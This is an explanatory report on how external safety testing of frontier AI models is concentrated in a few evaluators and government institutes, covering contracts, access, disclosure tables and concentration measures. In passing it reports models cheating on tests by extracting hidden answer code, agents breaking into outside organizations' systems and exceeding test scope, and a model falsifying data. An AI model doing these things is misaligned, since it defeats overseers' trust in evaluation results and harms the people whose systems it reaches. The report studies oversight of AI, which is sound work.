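# Concentration of external frontier model testing in a handful of organizations

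## Who tests frontier models from outside, and how a test is arranged

External testing of an AI model is testing by an organization that did not build it. It mostly involves frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which are developed by a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Around the release of a new model, a developer may let outside specialists, called external evaluators, examine it. They check whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it can pursue long projects without human direction, and whether it deceives its users. These kinds of harm are called risk areas. Four private groups (METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio) do much of this work, and one British and one American government institute also test models.

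Developers also test their own models, with staff who know them well. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a critical 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, recalled an employee of one developer dismissing outside testers as slow and much worse at eliciting a model's capabilities. The remark is anonymous and secondhand, but it may well be true. Even so, there is a case for outside testing, because developers have a commercial stake in the results. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute put independent checking of companies' claims first among the benefits. It also considered the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

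A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions that anyone can put to any released model, and developers can train on it, deliberately or not. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale held back the data for the 600-question chemistry test it built with the American institute. External evaluators can also keep their tasks private, and they can test versions of a model that the public never gets, such as one that will answer any request, however harmful.

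External evaluation overlaps with red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weak points. AI Lab Watch separated them by the labour involved: a red-teamer with relevant expertise might probe a model for about ten hours, while an evaluation team runs standardized tests that took it something like 10,000 hours to develop. Those figures are rough, and developers do not all draw the boundary in the same place. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's outside assessments under these headings:

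- **Independent evaluations.** Outside teams apply their own methods to a question about the model's abilities. For GPT-5, in 2025, the subjects included long autonomous work, cyberattack, the planning of laboratory experiments, and scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.
- **Methodology reviews.** Outsiders judge the developer's experiments and recommend changes. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few organizations outside the large developers have the machines to run that experiment.
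- **Subject-matter expert probing.** Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, experts devised biological scenarios, worked through them with a model that refuses nothing, and scored how much it would help a novice as against somebody like themselves.

Only independent evaluations are fully external tests. Reviewers of a developer's methodology can catch a bad experiment, but they still depend on evidence the developer produced.

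The practice dates from early 2023, when METR, then a project named ARC Evals, ran pilots on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as calling these pilots "informal". OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluation of early model versions since GPT-4. But in 2024, AI Lab Watch found no sign that METR had received special access after the first half of 2023, and the next partnership METR lists is its evaluation of GPT-4o, dated August 2024.

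### From invitation to publication

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) described in June, is a useful example because METR disclosed much about the terms. The developer has to start the engagement because nobody else can supply an unreleased model. Evaluators can test released models without permission, as METR did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out a policy under which, from the start, only the researchers directly involved know the developer's identity and the schedule, and they refer to the models by codename.

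The tester and the developer then sign a contract. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with testers, which allow them to publish noncommercial research once OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement are confidential. OpenAI also offers every tester compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some testers decline the money, including METR, though METR does use free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of a model.

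The evaluator then gets access to the model, though how much access varies widely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final version and another that it called "railfree", apparently one without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR got all of this through an API, which lets an evaluator's software send requests to the model. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

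Google gave its outside testers less access in 2024. A passage of its Gemini 1.5 report, quoted in the discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, describes "black-box" access to one version for a number of weeks, with the option of turning the safety filters down or off. AI Lab Watch explained that if a tester with deeper access than the public fails to draw out a dangerous ability, that is decent evidence that the public will fail too. A tester who sees only the product with its safeguards on cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

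Testing is largely elicitation, which means trying to bring out what the model can do. Testers rewrite prompts, connect the model to software tools, and sometimes train it further on the task. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result leads to one to two weeks of work that includes manual probing. A serious one leads to several weeks of expert red-teaming, sometimes with trials that measure whether people do a harmful task better with the model's help.

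A typical Irregular test runs for days or weeks, according to The Indian Express. Irregular tells the model to carry out a cyberattack inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment that often has no internet connection, and to do whatever the goal requires. Some goals are impossible, and in those cases Irregular scores the techniques the model tried.

Test results can be hard to interpret, as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate passed 270 hours, and when it excluded those attempts, the estimate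 was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

The evaluator reports to the developer before it reports to anyone else, which can get product flaws fixed very quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The developer's review is more delicate when the finding is a judgement about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported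 an informal understanding that they were checking only for confidential material, and said it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

The public usually learns the results from the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the evaluations done before the model's release. OpenAI includes summaries of outside assessments in its cards. Because the developer writes the card, an evaluator that wants to explain its own methods and doubts has to publish separately. METR and Irregular did so for GPT-5, and Apollo Research did so for OpenAI's o1, each after OpenAI's review.

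Some newer work is not tied to a release. In March 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, after reading an unredacted copy. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covered February and March, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sent the companies a draft a week ahead to notify them but did not ask for their approval. METR explains in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it wants such access because a test before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the developer's monitoring.

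### The four private groups

The groups do similar work but are quite different institutions. METR left the Alignment Research Center at the end of 2023 and became a standalone nonprofit. It refuses funding from frontier AI companies and donations from their employees. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months.

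Apollo Research began in 2023 under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, an established charity that housed the new project. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, because it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand for its evaluations. Its investors invested to expand its product business, which sells software for monitoring AI agents. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research, and the company has reserved board seats for directors independent of its funders.

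Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs (Irregular 2025; Calcalist), so the two names in system cards refer to one firm. It is an Israeli start-up whose backers include Sequoia and Redpoint, and by September 2025 it claimed annual revenue in the millions of dollars. In its account, OpenAI identifies SecureBio as the source of the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks in its outside evaluations, but doesn't describe SecureBio's legal form, size or funding.

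| Group | Legal form | Staff | Sources of money | Risk areas | Developers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | 32 named technical and operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff | Donations; small European AI Office contract; free tokens but no funding from AI companies | Autonomy, automated AI research, loss of control | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon |
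| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Not established | Seed investors; some philanthropy | Scheming | OpenAI by name; "all major labs" in 2025, by its own account |
| Irregular | Venture-backed company | About 45 | About $80 million in venture capital; customers | Cyberattack | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| SecureBio | Not established | Not established | Not established | Biological weapons | OpenAI |

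The last column probably understates the overlap, since it includes only developers that these sources name.

### The government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its evaluation team since November 2023. It tests models for chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, autonomous action and effects on society, and it tests how strong their safeguards are. A government tester can draw on national security expertise that a private group may lack.

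OpenAI works with the institute under a voluntary agreement. In the best-documented case, the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It had access to unreleased prototypes and could have individual protections switched off. The two teams met roughly weekly, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. This account comes from OpenAI, though it is consistent with the institute's stated purpose. The institute also gives money to METR, so the public and private testers are not wholly separate.

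Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It too has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, and it has tested the company's models in cyber, chemical and biological domains.

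The US center for AI safety has much less capacity than its British counterpart. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported in November 2026 that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

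## How much of the external testing falls to a few groups

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization behind it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, meaning the developer tested its own model. The remaining evaluations, about 166, average a little over two per card. The paper describes this external testing as thin, with the same evaluators recurring across developers.

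The paper also examined who funds the evaluators. Some developers fund the evaluators that help to test their models, and a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supports the rest. Some repetition would occur even if funders and evaluators were matched at random, but the paper found the funding significantly more concentrated than that. This comparison covers only funders, so it doesn't show that the testing work is more concentrated than chance would make it, because one foundation can support ten evaluators and one evaluator can draw on ten foundations.

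Both results depend on disclosure, as the paper acknowledges. Its network leaves out tests that no system card cites and grants that nobody announces. The 68% figure also depends on how developers write their cards. A developer that cites thirty small benchmarks in every card shifts the total towards internal testing far more than one that cites three large ones.

### Which evaluators tested which models

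A percentage of tests does not show which evaluators each developer relies on, so the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more useful here. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and twice a year it has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. The grades are matters of opinion, but the list of evaluators behind them comes from the developers' own documents and a survey the institute sent them. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and xAI was among the four that did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

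The table gives the risk areas each evaluator covered for one model from each of the five American developers. A dash means the developer did not list the evaluator for that model, though the evaluator may still have tested it. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

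| Evaluator | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark | xAI: Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Date of record* | *June 2026* | *June 2026* | *June 2026* | *June 2026* | *June 2026 (model card of November 2025)* |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sandbagging | — | Risk area not stated | Deception, evaluation awareness, loss of control | No disclosure |
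| Irregular | Cyberattack | — | — | Cyberattack | No disclosure |
| SecureBio | Biological weapons | — | — | Biological weapons | No disclosure |
| METR | No direct test; longer pilot on AI research and loss of control | — | — | — | No disclosure |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattack | Cyberattack; misalignment | — | — | No disclosure |
| CAISI (US government) | Biological weapons; cyberattack | — | — | — | No disclosure |
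| Other named evaluators | Gray Swan, FAR.AI: jailbreaks | — | Dreadnode, Vaultis: risk area not stated | Scale AI: harmful requests; HandshakeAI: jailbreaks; Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design: biological weapons | No disclosure |
| Unnamed evaluators | Red-teamers: cyber safeguards | — | Possible; the list is open-ended | — | No disclosure |
| *Evidence from other dates* | *September 2026, GPT-6 Astra: Irregular, Apollo Research, UK institute* | *From April 2026: Irregular, cyberattack. November 2026: METR, AI research* | *May 2026: agreement on US government testing* | — | *May 2026: agreement on US government testing* |

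OpenAI's list of outside testers is long and fairly stable. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named five for its o3 model: METR, Apollo Research, Irregular (then Pattern Labs) and the British and American government institutes. Four of them tested GPT-5.5 directly. METR had early access but, according to OpenAI, chose not to evaluate the model because METR's capacity was limited and the two organizations were already running a longer pilot. OpenAI credits the British institute with cyber tests in one sentence and with cyber, biological and chemical tests in another, so the table lists only the cyber tests.

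*Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, lists two evaluators that Anthropic named for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the British institute and Apollo Research. Both examined misalignment. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only the British institute, which examined cyberattack as well as misalignment.

The Opus 4.7 entry is almost certainly incomplete. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* identifies Irregular as Anthropic's evaluation partner in cybersecurity runs during which Claude models, including Opus 4.7, reached outside organizations' systems. The earliest of those incidents dates to April 2026, well before the institute stopped collecting evidence, yet the institute's entry for Anthropic does not mention Irregular. This relationship became public through an accident, and there may be others that are still not public.

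The institute's notes on Google's published safety documents mention only "third-party evaluators", who tested for strategic deception, sabotage of AI research and manipulation, among other things. In its survey response, Google said that its testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis and that the work covered four areas: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. It did not say which tester covered which area. Apollo specializes in deception, so it probably did that part, but this is a guess. A year earlier, Google named no testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

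Meta changed the most. The institute found no mention of external testing for Llama 4, but Meta listed eight organizations for Muse Spark. Some are only loosely comparable to METR or Apollo. Meta describes the work of Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design as "engagements" that included threat modelling, designing experiments and interpreting results, which sounds closer to consulting than to independent testing. Scale AI's independence is also doubtful, because Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

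xAI published nothing about outside testers of Grok 4.1. For the earlier Grok-4 it had told the institute that it commissioned external tests, that at least one tester had access for more than five weeks, and that this access extended to a version without harmlessness training or filters. It did not name the testers. If the answer is accurate, xAI gave an outsider longer access than any other American developer reported for its model in that edition, and nobody can check it.

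Some later evidence points to the same groups. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Irregular ran cyber tests on that model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% average success rate in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, mentions findings from the British institute and Apollo Research. METR tested an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates that model's release to 9 November and the release of GPT-6.2 to 17 November, and Google completed its Gemini 4 range on 18 November. Three of the five developers have therefore released successors to the models in the June entries.

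Across both editions of the index, Apollo Research worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta within about a year. Irregular worked with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. METR reviewed internal models from the same four developers as Apollo in early 2026. Only xAI has no known tie to any of the private groups.

### What the developers said about the terms

The survey asked five further questions about external tests before release, and one about whether those tests came before or after the company's staff began using the model widely. Z.ai, the fifth company to respond, said it had commissioned no such tests, and the other four answered unevenly.

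| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access given | Model without harmlessness training or filters | No answer | Model with safety filters off | Model without harmlessness training or filters |
| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | No answer | Two to three weeks | No answer |
| Limits on queries | Higher than for the public, but capped | No answer | Higher than for the public, but capped | Higher than for the public, but capped |
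| Publication | Varies by evaluator; OpenAI has the final say on its system card | Evaluators may publish after company review; company also writes a summary | Company writes a summary and has the final say | No answer |
| Retention of testers' data | None on request, where feasible | No answer | None, unless agreed | No answer |
| Timing | After broad internal use | No answer | No answer | Before broad internal use |

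Asked about organizations with no financial or governance ties to the developer, OpenAI listed CAISI, the British institute and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. This suggests that OpenAI pays those three groups enough to matter to them, though it did not say so. OpenAI maintains that payment never depends on a result. Google also pays its testers and says it checks each one for commercial and governance dependence. These answers agree with the ICML paper's finding that developers fund some of the organizations that evaluate them.

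The institute also looked for independent reviews of the developers' internal tests of dangerous abilities, and found none for any of the nine companies' models in the first table. Such reviews do happen, as when METR examined Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

### How the unit of counting changes the answer

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's share of a market as a percentage, square it, and add up the squares:

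HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has 100% of its market, which gives a score of 100², or 10,000, the maximum. A market with many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market split 70/30 scores 5,800 and one split 50/50 scores 5,000. Since 2023, American merger guidelines have treated markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

When applied to AI testing, this index can hide concentration within individual risk areas. Suppose four evaluators each do 25% of all external tests, so each contributes 625 and the total is 2,500. If one does all the cyber tests, another all the biological tests, another all the deception tests and another all the autonomy tests, the overall score is still 2,500, but each risk area scores 10,000. If the cyber evaluator closes or makes a mistake, the other three cannot fill in, because they do different work.

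A single concentration score for the whole field can also rank a safer arrangement as worse. Two hypothetical evaluators that share every risk area equally would score 5,000 overall, twice as much as the four specialists, even though a developer could always get a second opinion.

The developers' lists show surprisingly low concentration when measured by pairings of one named evaluator with one developer's model. The June 2026 record contains 19 such pairings, excluding METR's pilot and the unnamed red-teamers. Meta has eight, OpenAI seven, Google three and Anthropic one. Of the 14 evaluators involved, Apollo Research has three pairings, Irregular, SecureBio and the British institute have two each, and the other ten have one each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of the evaluators' shares is about 860, which would not worry an antitrust regulator in an ordinary market.

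That figure is arithmetically correct but a poor guide to how much external testing depends on a few groups. It gives Deloitte's advice to Meta on biosecurity the same weight as Apollo's search for deception in three developers' models. More than half of the pairings belong to organizations that appear once, and several of those organizations attacked a model's safeguards, advised on experiments or did work that the developer did not describe. The figure also gives METR no share of external testing, which is clearly a flaw. METR is left out because its work in this period concerned internal models and a longer pilot.

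Whether a model counts as tested is also less clear than a table suggests, because a tally of models records one test even when the testing was incomplete or used an early version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the British institute, which is on OpenAI's list for GPT-5.5, could not properly run the tests needed to verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. METR's test at Anthropic raises a similar doubt because METR examined an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released.

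Time would be a better unit than pairings if developers disclosed it. OpenAI and Google said only that the longest access lasted two to three weeks, and did not say who had it. MindStudio, a software vendor, wrote on its blog that Apollo Research had GPT-6 Astra for roughly three days. The claim is secondhand, but a difference that large would change the measured concentration. Suppose one evaluator has a model for 21 days and another has it for three. If each produces one evaluation, their shares are equal and the HHI is 5,000. Measured in days, their shares are 87.5% and 12.5%, and the HHI is about 7,800.

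The number of days is also an incomplete measure of testing. A small team that runs automated tasks around the clock may learn more in three days than a larger one learns in two weeks of manual probing, and an evaluator may have spent years building the tasks before testing began. The ICML paper's count of 519 evaluations has this problem to a greater degree, because a short multiple-choice benchmark and a month of expert work each count as one.

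### Single-source risk areas

A developer's risk area is single-source if the developer relies on only one external evaluator for it. Counting these areas avoids the problem in the invented example because it treats each kind of harm separately. The count below uses four areas that the developers' lists have in common, and it treats Apollo's work for Meta on evaluation awareness, deception and loss of control as one area. It includes only named evaluators that tested the model in question, and it leaves out jailbreak tests, which concern safeguards rather than a particular harm. Google and xAI are absent because neither disclosed which evaluator covered which area.

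| Risk area | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Meta: Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Three evaluators | **One:** UK institute | **One:** Irregular |
| Biological and chemical weapons | At least two | None named | Four |
| Deception and misalignment | **One:** Apollo Research | **One:** UK institute | **One:** Apollo Research |
| Autonomy and automated AI research | None for this model | None named | None named |

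Named evaluators covered eight of these twelve areas, and five of the eight had only one evaluator. Apollo Research and the British institute were each the sole evaluator in two areas, and Irregular in one. Coverage is weakest for deception, where each of the three developers relied on one outside organization. By contrast, OpenAI's cyber tests had three outside evaluators, one private and two governmental.

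The count of five single-source areas depends on the counting rules. METR's pilot with OpenAI and its early-2026 review of internal models both dealt with autonomy or loss of control. If they count, METR becomes the only evaluator of autonomy for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the total rises to eight areas out of eleven. If Irregular counts as an independent evaluator for Anthropic, Anthropic's cyber tests have two sources and the total falls by one. Whether it counts is unclear, because The Next Web describes the runs as Anthropic's own evaluations and Irregular as a partner in them. Meta's biological entry could add one to the total if only one of its four organizations actually ran tests.

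Newer models could also change the result. Futurum Group reports that the British institute found GPT-6 Astra pursuing actions outside its assigned scope, and that Apollo Research measured how often the model falsified data. Both tested whether the model behaves honestly and within its instructions, so OpenAI may no longer depend on Apollo alone in this area.

A high count of single-source areas is not always a sign of neglect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic named two evaluators, both on misalignment, so that model had no single-source areas. For Opus 4.7, it named one evaluator that covered two areas, so that model had two. But Opus 4.7 had outside cyber tests, while the published record includes none for Sonnet 4.5. Having one evaluator in an area is better than having none, and the four empty areas in the table deserve at least as much attention as the five single-source ones.

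### What undisclosed testing could change

The developers decide whether most of these tests take place and how much the public learns about them. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), external evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or pays for them. This was still the case in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators in their offices. The developers' published safety policies also give them wide discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI for independent evaluation "when available and feasible".

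New laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to summarize, in the report that accompanies a new model, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The text that the Future of Life Institute quotes from these laws does not mention evaluators' names. A developer could arguably comply by writing that two outside organizations tested the model for cyberattack risks. Disclosures like that would let readers count the risk areas that only one outside organization tested, but not see whether rival developers relied on the same one.

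Undisclosed testing could raise or lower the number of risk areas in which a developer has only one external evaluator. An undisclosed second evaluator would remove an area from that count, but a lone undisclosed evaluator in an area that now looks empty would add one, so fuller disclosure could easily make testing look more concentrated. Five developers and four risk areas give 20 combinations. The public record shows more than one evaluator for three of them. Among the other 17, the number with a single evaluator could in principle be anything from zero to 17.

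Google's answer narrows this slightly. Google named three evaluators and four tested areas, so either at least one evaluator covered more than one area or Google used others it did not name. If Google named all its evaluators and only one of them covered a second area, each area was tested by a single evaluator.

xAI's most likely undisclosed tester is a government. X-Risk Daily's *Microsoft, Google and xAI grant US government pre-deployment access to AI models* (2026), a newsletter item, reported that the three companies agreed on 5 May to let the US government test their models for national security purposes before release. Results from such tests may never appear in a system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including the American and British institutes, sometimes prefer not to publish their full findings. If American officials are now the only outsiders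 who test xAI's models, xAI has gone from no known evaluator to one in each area they cover.

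## Why the work collects in few organizations

A group that wants to test an unreleased model needs an invitation from its developer, and developers invite few groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that any user has, while a select few had early or privileged access. Several causes keep that select group small, and they reinforce one another because each makes it cheaper or safer for a developer to use a tester it already trusts than a new one.

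### Inviting the same tester again

To bring in a new tester, a developer has to negotiate a contract, check the tester's security and set up access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer may have no staff with experience of this work, or its experienced staff may have no time for it. Much of the work is done only once, so a tester that has already signed an agreement, passed the checks and kept information confidential is easier to invite again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests contract templates and a dedicated liaison at each company to reduce this work. Templates would help newcomers most, since they have no earlier contract to reuse.

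METR's work with OpenAI shows how one engagement leads to another. After the early tests of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In July and August, it worked with the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the earlier work carried over to the GPT-5.6 Sol test, for which OpenAI only had to update answers it had already given METR for the pilot of its Frontier Risk Report.

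In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations for embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's assignment includes another round of a monitoring test that it had recently done for OpenAI. Transluce and Goodfire were not among the testers that OpenAI named for o3 or GPT-5.5, so newcomers can be chosen, but OpenAI already knew the other two.

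Newcomers also have trouble becoming known. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes leave outside testers unnamed, which makes it hard for a second developer to approach them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes accrediting evaluators and brokering their relationships with AI companies. Both would give a developer some reason to trust a group it has never worked with.

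### The cost of building tests

Most of the work of building a set of tests is the same however many models an evaluator runs them on. If the tests take F hours to build and v hours to run on one model, an evaluator that tests n models spends F/n + v hours on each. At AI Lab Watch's rough figure of 10,000 hours for developing standardized tests, a group that tests one model spends 10,000 hours of development on it, and a group that tests twenty spends 500 on each. This favours a few evaluators that each serve several developers, even if no developer wants that outcome.

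A single test item can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly his team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-day vulnerabilities, on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose its value once somebody published it.

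These are Canal's own figures, and tests of this kind are probably near the expensive end. One frontier developer dismissed his concern, saying its model could find new flaws by itself using the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it would also let an unreleased model search for weaknesses in other people's systems.

Other fixed costs are less visible. To produce a figure comparable to METR's time horizons, a newcomer would have to pay skilled people to do the tasks or get the data from somebody who had. A trial of whether a model helps novices do something harmful needs a second group of novices who work without the model. Compute, the processing power that models run on, is another cost. Axios reported that larger cybersecurity tests use so much of it that they are becoming prohibitively expensive. OpenAI offers its testers free use of its models, but a group still trying to earn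 an invitation has to pay.

Cyber tests also need an environment that the model cannot leave. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the scope of a routine test, even though the institute ran it in controlled environments. OpenAI then set out plans for tighter monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and clearer rules for reporting incidents. These precautions are sensible, but they also make it harder for a small group to start testing.

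### Tests that wear out

An evaluator cannot pay these costs once and be done. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how a test item loses its value as AI models improve. Their measure of how well an item distinguishes between the best models is:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

θ is the difficulty of the item and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c, because an item that every model solves or every model fails does not distinguish between them. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, for instance because it has appeared in training data. As c rises, old items stop being informative and evaluators need harder ones.

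Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a test item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. Their supporting data on expert earnings come from micro1, a vendor of expert labour, which has an interest in the conclusion that such labour is scarce and valuable. They also show that a private test-maker will invest too little if it receives only part of a good test's value to society.

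The model explains why good tests are scarce, but it doesn't directly explain why few organizations make them. Tests that wear out could even help newcomers, since established groups lose part of their head start. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites this line in arguing for messier, real-world tests. METR's existing tasks could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both cases, established groups need new tests just as newcomers do.

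An organization with steady funding can pay for that rebuilding more easily. A new group without a record of past tests would find it hard to match METR's donations or Irregular's venture capital. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who was paying for evaluators' work and said the field needs "a viable business model".

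### Short notice

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, so they rely on existing tools. That is a serious obstacle for a group whose tests are unfinished, especially now that some testers get days instead of weeks. An established group can start as soon as it has access. METR, for example, used its existing Time Horizon 1.1 suite on GPT-5.6 Sol.

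Outside testers get short notice partly because of how developers schedule tests. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Starting earlier would give them more time, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the model may then change so much before release that the results no longer apply to it.

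If short notice is an important cause, longer engagements should allow more evaluators to take part. Apollo's embedded work at OpenAI will last four months, long enough to build at least some new tests during that time. OpenAI also chose two newer groups for the same programme, which is consistent with this explanation but is only one case.

### Security, confidentiality and liability

A developer takes a risk when it gives an outsider deep access. Charnock and colleagues write that a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs may be able to work out the model's size and architecture. A malicious tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several developers could also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

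*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the precautions that developers ask testers to take. A tester must follow strict rules on data and confidentiality, and must show that it can handle privileged access responsibly before it receives any. An established tester can point to its previous work, but a newcomer has to find other proof and may have to pay for secure offices, vetted staff and monitored computers before it has any clients.

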